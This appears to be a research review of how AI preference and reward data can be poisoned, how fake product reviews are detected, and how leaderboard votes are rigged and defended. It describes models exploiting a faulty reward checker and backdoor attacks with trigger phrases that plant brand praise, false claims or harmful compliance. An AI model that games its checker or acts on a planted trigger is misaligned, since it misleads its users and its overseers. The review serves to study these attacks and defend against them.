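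In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using an automatic checker that rewarded correct answers, then introduced errors into the checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning. But when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write what looked like computer code with an arbitrary number as its output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The faulty rule had applied to very few answers at the start, so the initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage.

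When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, though its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. In a version where the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. In one of these studies, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, though another model collapsed at 30%. These results apply to preference data only by analogy, because a faulty checker gives full marks to a wrong answer, while bought labels might raise its score only a little.

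### Planted praise for brands

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs to two public datasets to make a language model speak well or badly of a chosen subject, an attack that a marketing team might have reason to attempt. The six subjects included Coca Cola, Pfizer and Shell. An AI model wrote the planted answers, which closely resembled the originals. The additions came to 1% of a 349,000-pair Reddit dataset and 4.6% of a 44,000-pair portion of HH-RLHF.

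Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%. But on HH-RLHF, the contaminated reward models preferred a favourable planted answer to the original winner 95% of the time, compared with 30% for a clean reward model. On the Reddit data, the rate rose less, from 62% to 91%. The clean model already preferred most of the planted answers there, perhaps because the AI that wrote them was a more skilful writer than the Reddit users.

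The researchers then trained a language model in three rounds. In each round, it wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model learned to imitate that answer. The planted opinion tended to become more common with each round. The attack met the researchers' criteria for success, which included reaching at least 10% of prompts, in 18 of 24 cases. In 10 of the 12 cases where the planted opinion was favourable, the top-ranked answers to at least 95% of prompts praised the subject, even when the prompt was unrelated to it. Users would soon notice a chatbot that behaved like this. Negative opinions were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in no more than 3% of the top answers.

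The 1% and 4.6% figures understate the attack because the planted answers also entered an earlier stage of training, where the language model imitates example answers. They made up 5.1% of the examples from Reddit and 2.3% of those from HH-RLHF. This led the language model to produce answers with the desired mention, which the reward model could then select. The attack succeeded whenever more than 5.3% of the language model's answers after that stage contained the mention. At that rate, a set of 32 answers has an 82% chance of including at least one with the mention, compared with only 3% at a rate of 0.1%.

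In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared how vulnerable 22 language models were to contaminated preference data. They altered 3% of the HH-RLHF dataset so that preferred answers mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the prompt contained a particular phrase, then trained each model on it with DPO. When the phrase was present, mentions rose by an average of 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Without it, most models behaved almost normally. The increase also varied by subject, and for Llama-3-8b it was 6 points for Tesla and 86 for Trump.

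Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, vulnerability generally increased with size, while in the Yi-1.5 family it decreased.

Fu and colleagues also varied the contaminated share from 0.01% to 5% and found that mentions grew roughly exponentially. Their formula for Tesla in Llama-3-8b is

ln(frequency) = 143.37r − 7.41

where *r* is the contaminated share of the data. This gives a frequency of about 0.3% at 1% contamination, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The researchers take the pattern as a warning that even a little contamination can have a substantial effect. But it also means that the effect can be almost invisible until the share reaches a few percent, so a test at 1% could be falsely reassuring.

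### One user's votes can change a shared model

The attackers in these experiments could write answers and insert them into the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker could only type prompts and vote answers up or down, as an ordinary user can. This simulated user prompted the model so that it sometimes made a false statement, then upvoted that statement when it appeared.

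The main tests used Zephyr-7B, a small openly available model, and KTO, a training method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. Each training set had 2,000 items, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The researchers then asked new questions without the attacker's special prompts:

- When asked to choose between two statements about an invented animal, the original model picked the false one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack.
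- For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.
- In open-ended programming tasks, the trained model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its solutions.

Scores on a short standard test of general ability stayed about the same. Because all users share one model, a change like this would affect everyone, not just the person who voted.

For fake news, 100 malicious items were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed 100 malicious items with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time.

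The effects were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer about the animal or the news. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 items, it reverted to what it had said before, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the data. In a preliminary test with 10,000 items, half of them malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. DPO had smaller effects than KTO, shifting answers to two-option questions by about 11% and producing false content in 5% of open-ended answers. These results suggest that the choice of method matters a good deal, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

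The attack works only if the provider retrains on user votes, accepts the attacker's prompts and votes without filtering them, and lets one person contribute perhaps 1% to 10% of the data. The GPT-4o episode shows that a provider may train on users' votes, but not that it would accept hundreds of suspicious ones from one account. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

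### Does more honest data dilute the contamination?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that adding clean data does not always dilute the effect of malicious data. The researchers planted malicious documents in the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. About 250 documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Smaller fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern.

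Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that an attacker who adds preference pairs needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset, according to Yang, Xu and Lai's *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). That paper studies an attacker who instead reverses existing labels, under a simplified form of DPO. The minimum number of reversals depends on how strongly the honest data weigh against the behaviour the attacker wants.

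These results may be compatible because they concern different goals. The 250 documents taught models to react to a trigger, and clean text contains little that bears on that trigger. The theoretical attacker wants to move the model's whole pattern of answers to a chosen target, and the honest data counteract that change. Hillel and colleagues explain their result similarly, suggesting that ordinary feedback can't cancel the false claim because it is mostly unrelated to it.

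If this is right, the most useful number is the ratio of bought labels to honest ones on the same subject. A campaign for an obscure product might need only a few hundred labels, however large the dataset is. A campaign to make a chatbot more flattering would compete with honest labels throughout the data, so it should cost more as the dataset grows.

### Several stages of training, and some partial defences

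Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that testing one stage of training at a time can be misleading. Their attack aimed to make a model comply with harmful requests when a secret phrase appeared. Contaminating only the reward model's data had no meaningful effect, even at 5%, and clean preference training almost erased an attack on the earlier stage, where the model learns from example answers. The attack worked when the researchers contaminated both stages. Under DPO, contaminating the preference data alone was enough, but the attack needed 2% of the pairs to succeed every time.

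These findings support Baumgärtner and colleagues' proposal to guard against contamination by getting the example answers and the preference data from different sources, or at least using a trusted source for the reward model's data. In their tests, a clean reward model seldom picked planted answers until they made up most of the language model's answers. Separation would help less if the same company or campaign could reach both sources.

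Methods designed for noisy labels have worked less well. Fu and colleagues tested a version of DPO built to handle mislabelled data against an attack meant to make answers less helpful or more harmful. It reduced the average damage from 30.0 points under ordinary DPO to 28.6. Another method, IPO, reduced it to 22.7, perhaps because it is less prone to overfitting. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, offers an explanation. Noise-resistant training can shrink a planted preference, but the reward model still learns its direction, and later training can enlarge it again. Newer proposals, such as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), account for a limited number of deliberately reversed labels.

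Some contamination fails without any special defence. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a DPO experiment in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers with a negative view of AI. The models learned to prefer those answers on nearly all the contaminated pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts. Learning to prefer one answer over another may therefore have a limited effect on the answers a model writes.

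### Which figures apply to paid praise?

The table brings together the main results, along with two lower figures that *SAFER* (2025) cites from earlier research.

| Source | Contamination | Share of data | Target | Measured effect | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Labels swapped at random | 16.3% or 32.6%, depending on the reward model | None | Reward margin halved | Careless rating |
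| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Planted answers | 1% or 4.6% of preference pairs, plus 5.1% or 2.3% of example answers | Praise for a named subject | Praise in at least 95% of top answers in 10 of 12 cases | Deliberate attack with the aim of paid praise |
| Fu and colleagues | Altered answers with a trigger phrase | 3% | Mentions of a brand or political subject | Average rise of 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model | Deliberate attack, partly commercial |
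| Hillel and colleagues | One user's prompts and votes | 10% of 2,000 items | A false claim about an invented animal | Chosen 51% or 65% of the time in two-option questions, up from 5% | Deliberate attack through ordinary feedback |
| Hillel and colleagues | One user's prompts and votes | About 1% | Fake financial news | Chosen 73% of the time in two-option questions, up from 34% | Deliberate attack through ordinary feedback |
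| Sanderson and colleagues | Reversed labels with a trigger phrase | 2% under DPO | Harmful answers | Success in every test | Deliberate attack |
| *SAFER* | Contaminated pairs under DPO | 0.5% | Hidden harmful behaviour | Behaviour successfully planted | Deliberate attack |
| *SAFER* | Reversed labels selected by an algorithm | 0.3% | Manipulated model behaviour | Manipulation succeeded | Deliberate attack |

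None of these experiments involved paying people to praise a model or a product. The lowest figures come from experiments in which attackers could either choose which labels to reverse or insert their own text. A paid rater usually sees two answers that a model has already written and can only pick one. If neither answer mentions the sponsor's brand, the rater can't favor it. The rater's influence also depends on how often the subject comes up and how many honest raters judge answers on that subject.

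Hillel and colleagues' experiment introduces contamination in the way most like ordinary feedback, while the goal of Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiment is closest to that of paid praise. Together they make it plausible that a concentrated campaign could change a model by contaminating a few percent of its preference data, or less on a subject the data rarely covers, but they don't establish how much contamination from paid raters it would take.

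It would also be hard to prove that paid praise had caused a model's preference for a brand. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3, a model whose training data are public. In answers to requests for recommendations, the brand in question appeared only three times among the preferred answers and once among the rejected ones. Yet DPO shifted which brands and products the model chose. When asked to choose a sauce, a version of OLMo 3 picked pesto 5% of the time before training on example answers, 27% afterward and 67% after DPO.

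The new brand preferences seem to come from the AI models that supplied or judged the answers. GPT-4o judged the preference data for a related model, Tulu 3, and DPO moved that model's brand choices towards the brands GPT-4o prefers by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14). A model can apparently pick up a judge's brand preferences from judgments about other things. Deleting every pair that names a brand might therefore leave the preference in place, whether or not anyone had paid for it.

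## How are paid and fake product reviews detected?

Detectors of fake reviews use five kinds of evidence: the wording, the pattern of ratings, the timing, the reviewer's history, and the network of who reviewed which products. Network evidence is the hardest to disguise, and it did slightly better than the rest in a study of Amazon products whose sellers had been seen buying reviews. All five kinds can miss a sincere review from a customer who got a reward. Even a good detector can be wrong about half of the reviews it flags.

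### Wording, when people write the fakes

The first large studies looked for copied text. *Review Spam Detection* searched 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.14 million people for *opinion spam*, the research term for fake or irrelevant reviews. Many of the reviews were duplicates or near-duplicates. Some reviewers had posted the same text about different products, and some texts appeared under several accounts.

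*Opinion Spam and Analysis* (Jindal and Liu, 2008) treated duplicate reviews as fakes and trained a program to tell them from other reviews. Given one duplicate and one other review, the program ranked the duplicate as more suspicious 78% of the time. But *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) points out that a duplicate isn't necessarily deceptive. Careful forgers also avoid duplicates by writing a new review each time.

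Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, commissioned fake reviews so they could be sure the reviews were fake. They paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and write a realistic, favourable review as if they were a guest at one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. For comparison, they took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, matched for length. They left out first-time reviewers, whose reviews are more likely to be fake.

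Their best classifier counted single words, pairs of neighbouring words and broad categories such as emotional language. It learned a weight for each from labelled examples and added up the weights to classify new reviews. It was right 89.8% of the time on hotels it had not seen in training. Three student volunteers who judged 160 of the reviews were right 53% to 62% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. They labelled too few reviews fake, and one labelled fewer than 12% fake, though half were. The researchers had first tried paid judges from Mechanical Turk, but some seemed to click at random to earn money faster.

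The classifier's weights suggest why it did better. Genuine reviews more often contained words like "floor", "bathroom" and "small", while fakes more often contained "Chicago", "vacation", "my husband" and "I". People who have never seen the hotel find it hard to describe its layout, so they write about their trip and themselves.

This clue is much weaker against Amazon reviewers whom sellers recruit on Facebook, because they order the product and can describe it. The classifier may also have partly learned how Mechanical Turk workers differ from TripAdvisor users, which would not help it find fakes elsewhere.

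### Wording, when AI writes the fakes

People are no better at spotting AI-written reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 people 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by a ChatGPT model told to sound casual and make occasional mistakes. Participants were right 50.8% of the time and caught only 36% of the fakes. Their suspicion of strong praise made them more likely to reject genuine five-star reviews. Seven general-purpose chatbots were between 36% and 50% accurate and caught only about 9% of the fakes.

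Purpose-built detectors do far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa, on human writing from before 2020 and AI-written equivalents. The table gives the results for Amazon reviews, with a range across the four AI models that wrote the fakes.

| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged | AI reviews missed |
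|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0% to 0.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 0% to 1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5% to 5% |
| RoBERTa | 31% | 26% to 51% |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose each detector's cut-off to suit the texts they were testing. Short reviews are harder to classify, and the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged only 30 words. On Amazon reviews under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human ones and missed at most 1.5% of the AI ones, though the sample was small. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites them to seem human. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught most of them. The researchers expect a continuing arms race, and the AI models they tested are now more than a year old.

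A detector can do much worse on kinds of text that were missing from its training data. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained a version of RoBERTa on AI-written reviews of businesses, and it got an F1 score of 99.98% on similar reviews. F1 combines how many texts of each kind a detector finds with how often its labels are right. The score stayed above 99% on reviews from three AI models that were new to the detector, though these were written from the same prompts. It fell to between 30% and 41% on film reviews, news and Reddit posts from another collection. A detector trained on all these kinds of text scored above 95% on each.

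Text detection can still work well on AI-written reviews, but it doesn't show whether somebody paid for the review, since an honest customer may use a chatbot to tidy up their English and a paid reviewer may type every word. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. That would stop someone from generating thousands of reviews without buying anything, but it wouldn't stop the reviewers recruited on Facebook.

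### Ratings, timing and reviewer history

A product that buys reviews may have an unusually large share of five-star ratings. It may also have a wave of praise followed by complaints, as real customers start to use it. A researcher interviewed for Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* therefore advises shoppers to read the most recent reviews and ignore the five-star ones.

To find bursts of reviews, a detector compares the number of new reviews with the product's usual rate. If a product normally gets two reviews a week, and reviews arrive independently at a steady rate, a week with 12 or more would occur about once in 730,000 weeks. But a site with 65,000 such products has 3.4 million product-weeks a year, so chance alone would produce four or five of these bursts annually, and sales and advertising would produce many more.

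Timing can also reveal manipulation across a whole site without identifying individual fakes. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where people rate businesses. They reasoned that a new or cheaper OpenAI model would make fake reviews easier to produce, mainly unverified ones, which have no confirmed purchase. In the week after a release or price cut, the average rating in unverified reviews fell slightly relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models accounted for most of the effect, and short bursts of reviews also followed their release.

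Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack competitors. Doing this costs less on Trustpilot than on Amazon because an unverified Trustpilot review needs no purchase. They also point out that Trustpilot may simply be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism, which would leave more of the criticism visible.

Fake reviewers can be detected from their history, including how often they post, how extreme their ratings are and whether they repeat themselves. *Spotting Opinion Spammers using Behavioral Footprints* (Mukherjee, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) assumed that spammers and ordinary reviewers have different habits. Its program sorts reviewers into these two groups without labelled examples, but works less well if fake reviewers behave normally. The survey *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes a system called TwoFace, whose designers found only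 small differences in behaviour between manipulators and regular users. Manipulators were easier to identify by their connections to other suspicious reviewers.

### Finding a group in a small network

Sellers recruit reviewers from a limited pool of people, so connections between reviewers and products help detect paid reviews. A made-up example shows how three detection methods use these connections. Seven people have reviewed six products, and the sellers of the lamp, the fan and the scale have each paid Ann, Ben and Cal.

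| Reviewer | Products reviewed |
|---|---|
| Ann | Lamp, fan, scale |
| Ben | Lamp, fan, scale |
| Cal | Lamp, fan, scale |
| Dee | Lamp, kettle |
| Eli | Kettle, rug |
| Fay | Rug, mug |
| Gus | Mug |

**Group mining.** In *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012) first look for people who repeatedly review the same products. Suppose a group must have at least three products in common. Ann, Ben and Cal all reviewed the same three, and nobody else shares more than one product with anyone. A site with two million reviewers has about two trillion possible pairs, and even more possible groups of three or more. The search is still feasible because a group can share three products only if every pair within it does, so the program can discard any group containing a pair that doesn't.

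The program then ranks the groups by how suspiciously they behave. According to Dejan Marketing's *Discovering Fake Consumer Reviews With GSRank*, the warning signs include high ratings, posting within a short time of each other and being among the first to review a product. Mukherjee and colleagues were surprised to find that fake groups were much easier to label by hand than individual fake reviews. Ann's review of the lamp may look ordinary by itself, but less so if Ann, Ben and Cal all gave five stars to the same three products in the same week.

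*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) searches for a set of reviewers and products with unusually many reviews between them. In its simplest form, it measures a set's density by dividing the number of reviews in the set by the total number of reviewers and products. It starts with the whole network, repeatedly removes the reviewer or product with the fewest remaining reviews, and keeps the densest set it finds.

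| Removed | Reviews left | People and products left | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 13 | 1.23 |
| Gus | 15 | 12 | 1.25 |
| Mug | 14 | 11 | 1.27 |
| Fay | 13 | 10 | 1.30 |
| Rug | 12 | 9 | 1.33 |
| Eli | 11 | 8 | 1.38 |
| Kettle | 10 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Dee | 9 | 6 | 1.50 |
| Ann | 6 | 5 | 1.20 |

Density peaks when only Ann, Ben, Cal and their three products remain. The three reviewers could try to hide by also reviewing popular products that nobody paid them to review, a tactic called camouflage. This doesn't remove any of the nine reviews inside the block, so the block's density stays at 1.50. But the extra reviews could make the surrounding network look denser, so FRAUDAR gives less weight to reviews of products with many reviewers. One possible weight is 1/ln(*d* + 5), where *d* is the number of people who reviewed the product. A review of the fan, which has three reviewers,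 would then count as 0.48, and a review of a bestseller with 10,000 reviewers would count as 0.11.

The same reasoning applies to hijacked accounts, whose owners' real reviews act as camouflage. When Hooi and colleagues ran FRAUDAR on a Twitter network of 1.47 billion follows, it found a dense block of more than 4,000 accounts. Most had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

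**Links between products.** The third method links two products if anyone has reviewed both, then calculates each product's clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among its neighbours that are also linked. The fan's neighbours are the lamp and the scale, which are linked, so its coefficient is 1. The kettle's neighbours are the lamp and the rug, which are not linked, so its coefficient is 0. The lamp's coefficient is one third, because Dee's review links it to the kettle and only one of the three pairs among its neighbours is linked. An honest customer can therefore lower the coefficient of a product with paid reviews and make it look less suspicious, which is one reason to combine several measures.

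An unusual overlap in the products people review doesn't prove that they were paid. Enthusiasts for a niche hobby may buy the same few products, and people in a legitimate free-product programme may receive the same ones.

### Testing the evidence on known buyers

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, tested these methods on the roughly 1,500 Amazon products from the Facebook groups and 2,714 competing products. For each kind of evidence, they trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. The ranking score in the table is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen product whose seller bought reviews as more suspicious than a randomly chosen competing product.

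| Evidence | Ranking score | Buyers caught | Competitors cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.890 | 80% | 84% |
| Ratings, timing and other review data | 0.874 | 75% | 86% |
| Words | 0.857 | 56% | 93% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 79% |
| All combined | 0.932 | 83% | 88% |

Network data performs only slightly better than ratings and timing, but its greater advantage is that sellers would find it hard to disguise. A seller can easily ask reviewers to spread out their posts or vary their wording, but avoiding shared reviewers means finding people who don't work for other sellers. Two network measures alone gave a ranking score of 0.879. One was the clustering coefficient, and the other gives a product a high score if it shares reviewers with other high-scoring products.

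The true accuracy may differ from these figures because nobody confirmed that the competitors had not bought reviews. If some had done so through other channels, correctly flagging them would have counted as an error.

Sherry He and colleagues then tried to find suspicious products without using labels. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products, with 11 million reviews, into 20 clusters. Two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of those whose sellers the trained classifier had identified as buying reviews. This overlap is encouraging, but the comparison is partly circular because the clustering and the classifier both relied on network measures.

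A newer working paper, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026), uses only public data, so regulators and journalists could apply its method without Amazon's help. The method identified 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom researchers had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that sellers had advertised in the Facebook groups. In Amazon reviews up to 2023, the method links about one in eight verified five-star reviews to what looks like coordinated recruitment. That estimate is less certain than the other two results because it includes products that nobody had observed being advertised.

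### Each source of labels misses different fakes

To train or test a detector, researchers need reviews or products they know are fake or genuine. They have taken these labels from several sources, and each source misses different cases.

| Source of labels | Example | Fakes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Jindal and Liu's Amazon duplicates | Fakes with original wording |
| A platform's own filter | The Yelp restaurant study | Fakes that get past the filter |
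| Commissioned fakes | Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews | Fakes by people who used the product, or by experienced forgers |
| Observed recruitment | He and colleagues' Amazon products | Fakes bought where no researcher was watching |

A detector trained on labels from a platform's filter learns to imitate the filter. If researchers also test it on that filter's labels, catching a fake that the filter missed counts as an error. He et al. argue that such labels can't be used to learn how to find the many fakes that filters currently miss. Fakes commissioned by researchers avoid this problem but may not resemble real fakes. Fornaciari, Cagnina and Rosso, in *Fake Opinion Detection*, examine how similar the two are and note that most studies have no real fakes to test against.

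Observing sellers recruit reviewers gives the most realistic labels, but these labels apply to products rather than individual reviews. Facebook posts can show that a seller was buying reviews for a product, but not which ones were bought. A method that works well on these labels may still be unable to determine whether a particular five-star review is genuine.

None of these sources covers a satisfied customer who gets a $5 coupon for a review and writes what they think. The purchase, the account and the opinion are all real, and a customer who does this only once shares no unusual pattern of products with other reviewers. The reward may have made the review warmer, as it did for the students who reviewed their dining hall, but that effect appears only in a comparison of averages, so a reader of one warm review can't tell whether the coupon or the product made it warm. The clearest evidence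 is the seller's record of the payment, which the review site may never see.

### Why half of the flags can be wrong

Suppose 5% of reviews are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine reviews. Out of 10,000 reviews, 500 are fake and the detector catches 450 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 genuine ones. Only 450 of its 925 flags are correct, or about 49%. In general,

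share of flags that are correct = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *r* is the share of reviews that are fake, *t* the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine reviews that it wrongly flags.

A fake rate of 5% is a reasonable assumption for some sites. Trustpilot removes about 6% of its reviews as fake, according to Lerman and colleagues, but that excludes the fakes it misses. Meng and colleagues cite a British government study that put the rate at 10% or more for product reviews on some shopping sites. If 10% of reviews were fake, two thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct, compared with only 15% if 1% were fake.

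The same problem affects the Amazon classifier. About 36% of the products in He and colleagues' data were buying reviews, so roughly 80% of the classifier's flags would be correct when it combines all the evidence. On a site where only 5% of products buy reviews, only 27% would be correct at the same error rates.

Reducing false alarms helps most. If the detector in the first example wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine reviews instead of 5%, about 90% of its flags would be correct. Jabarian and Imas therefore recommend that a site decide what rate of false alarms it can tolerate and set the detector's cut-off accordingly. A stricter cut-off usually misses more fakes. Requiring a second kind of evidence also reduces false alarms, but less so if both kinds tend to be wrong about the same reviews. For example, a sale can produce both a burst of reviews and a run of five-star ratings.

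The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the site does with it. Deleting all 925 flagged reviews would cut the share of fakes from 5% to about 0.6%, but it would also remove 475 genuine reviews. If most of those were enthusiastic, honest sellers' ratings would fall. Banning sellers is riskier, since a seller could get a competitor banned by buying fake reviews for it. He and colleagues suggest showing suspected products lower in search results instead, which would cancel the profit from buying reviews and do less harm to innocent sellers.

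## Do those detection methods work on votes and preference labels for AI?

Some of the methods do, but a vote provides much less evidence than a review. A review comes with text, sometimes a confirmed purchase and often the reviewer's history, while a leaderboard vote may be a single click from a visitor with no verified identity. Honest voters also disagree often, so an unusual vote is weak evidence of manipulation. Paid labels provide more evidence because vendors know who their workers are and can test them, but the usual checks are better at catching careless workers than bribed ones.

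The evidence on detection is also weaker for leaderboard votes than for Amazon reviews. The Amazon researchers had a list of products whose sellers they had watched recruiting reviewers, while the studies of leaderboard votes used simulated cheating.

### What carries over from reviews

Network methods lose the most effectiveness when applied to votes. Paid Amazon reviewers stand out because they review the same few products, but Arena chooses which models a visitor judges. Comparing two visitors' verdicts is also difficult because they may not have judged any of the same pairs. Arena's 427 text models form about 91,000 pairs. If all pairs were equally likely, two visitors with 100 votes each would have only a 10% chance of judging a pair in common.

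Other links between accounts, such as a shared device, internet address or unusual prompt, still help. Bursts of votes are a weaker clue, because Arena shows newly released models more often. A sudden change in a model's win rate is more suspicious than a sudden rise in its number of votes.

| Evidence | Votes on a leaderboard | Labels from paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | None in the vote, but prompts may repeat | Written reasons, if the task requires them |
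| Pattern of ratings | Choices that ordinary voters rarely make | Wrong answers to test questions, or unusual disagreement |
| Timing | Bursts of votes, after allowing for new releases | Time spent on each task |
| History | Available if visitors log in | Usually available to the vendor |
| Network | Shared devices and prompts | Shared devices and accounts |

### A likelihood test for voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a statistical test for suspicious voters in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The site first uses past votes to estimate how often ordinary visitors would make each choice. If a visitor's actual choices have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the votes are independent, the likelihood of the whole sequence is

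L = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

and the test statistic is

T = −2 ln L

A higher T means a less likely sequence. To judge whether a visitor's T is unusually high, the site simulates many ordinary visitors and calculates T for each. The p-value is the share of simulated visitors whose T is at least as high as the real visitor's. Huang and colleagues flag anyone with a p-value below 0.01.

Suppose a visitor wants to promote a weak model, which we can call the target, and casts five votes:

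| Comparison | Visitor's choice | Ordinary visitors who choose it | Contribution to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target against A | Target | 20% | 3.22 |
| B against C | B | 70% | 0.71 |
| Target against D | Target | 10% | 4.61 |
| E against F | E | 60% | 1.02 |
| Target against G | Target | 25% | 2.77 |

L is 0.0021 and T is 12.33. Five votes can produce only 32 different sequences, so we can calculate the p-value exactly instead of simulating it. The p-value is the combined probability of all sequences no more likely than this one. It is 0.68%, so the site flags the visitor. If the visitor had chosen G in the last comparison, the p-value would have been 3.7%, and the visitor would have passed.

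A threshold of 0.01 wrongly flags up to 1% of honest visitors, even if the test's assumptions hold. As with fake reviews, most flags could be wrong if cheaters are rare. The true error rate may be higher, because the test assumes that every honest visitor has average tastes. Someone who sincerely dislikes long answers will keep voting against the majority and may be flagged.

The formula also gives little protection against votes for a strong model. Suppose ordinary visitors choose a leading model 70% of the time against every opponent. A visitor who is paid to choose it every time produces the most likely sequence possible, so the p-value is 1. A separate check could count the model's wins, but it would need 13 in a row before the probability of an honest visitor producing the same run fell below 1%. If all 427 models appeared equally often, a visitor would need about 2,800 comparisons to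 see the model 13 times.

In simulations, some voters always favoured the target and chose at random between other models. The test could identify them from those random choices. Voters who instead followed the public ranking in those comparisons easily avoided detection.

### Publishing slightly wrong scores

To catch voters who copy the ranking, Huang and colleagues suggest adding random errors to the published scores and keeping the true ones private. Ordinary visitors judge the answers, so their votes should follow the true scores. A voter who copies the leaderboard will also copy its errors. The site can then calculate

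Λ = probability of the votes under the published scores / probability of the votes under the true scores

A high ratio suggests that the visitor is copying.

This works quickly only if the errors are fairly large. Suppose model A is truly 10 Elo points ahead of model B, but the site publishes B as 10 points ahead. Ordinary visitors choose A 51.4% of the time, while a voter who imitates the published odds chooses B 51.4% of the time. The ratio would reach 100 to 1 after about 2,800 votes on pairs like this. If both gaps were 50 points instead of 10, about 110 votes would be enough.

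But errors of that size would make the leaderboard much less useful, since only 26 points separated Arena's top ten text models in November. Huang and colleagues found that more noise improved detection but also significantly changed the order of the models. They measured this loss of accuracy as the average number of places a model moved.

Deliberately publishing wrong scores could also damage trust in the leaderboard, and someone cheating might still be able to estimate the true scores from the votes that Arena makes public.

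### Other defences against dishonest votes

Min and colleagues tested three defences in their simulations of vote rigging. The simplest suspends voters who make the same choice many times in a row, discarding their next 200 votes. It targets the strategy of voting for one model whenever it appears and otherwise abstaining, which produces long runs of abstentions. Even when the limit was 100 identical choices in a row, the rule removed 80% of the strategy's gain. It doesn't stop voters who vary their choices, and it could suspend an honest visitor who uses Arena as a free chatbot and seldom votes.

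Their second defence, the likelihood test, worked against voters who chose at random and against one of the two more elaborate strategies, in which the voter also used comparisons that didn't include the target. But when these voters partly imitated ordinary users, detection accuracy fell to 20%, and the target kept more than 85% of its gain. The other elaborate strategy, which relied only on public scores, was hard to detect even without imitation.

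The third defence discards any vote in which a strong favourite loses. It filters votes rather than voters, so it still works if someone uses many accounts. When the researchers discarded every loss by a model with a predicted win rate above 70%, the two elaborate strategies still raised the target by six and seven places, compared with about ten without the filter.

This filter also introduces a bias. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter deletes the 25% of honest votes that go the other way, and the stronger model appears to win every time. Applying it to every vote on the leaderboard would exaggerate the gaps in the existing ranking and make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

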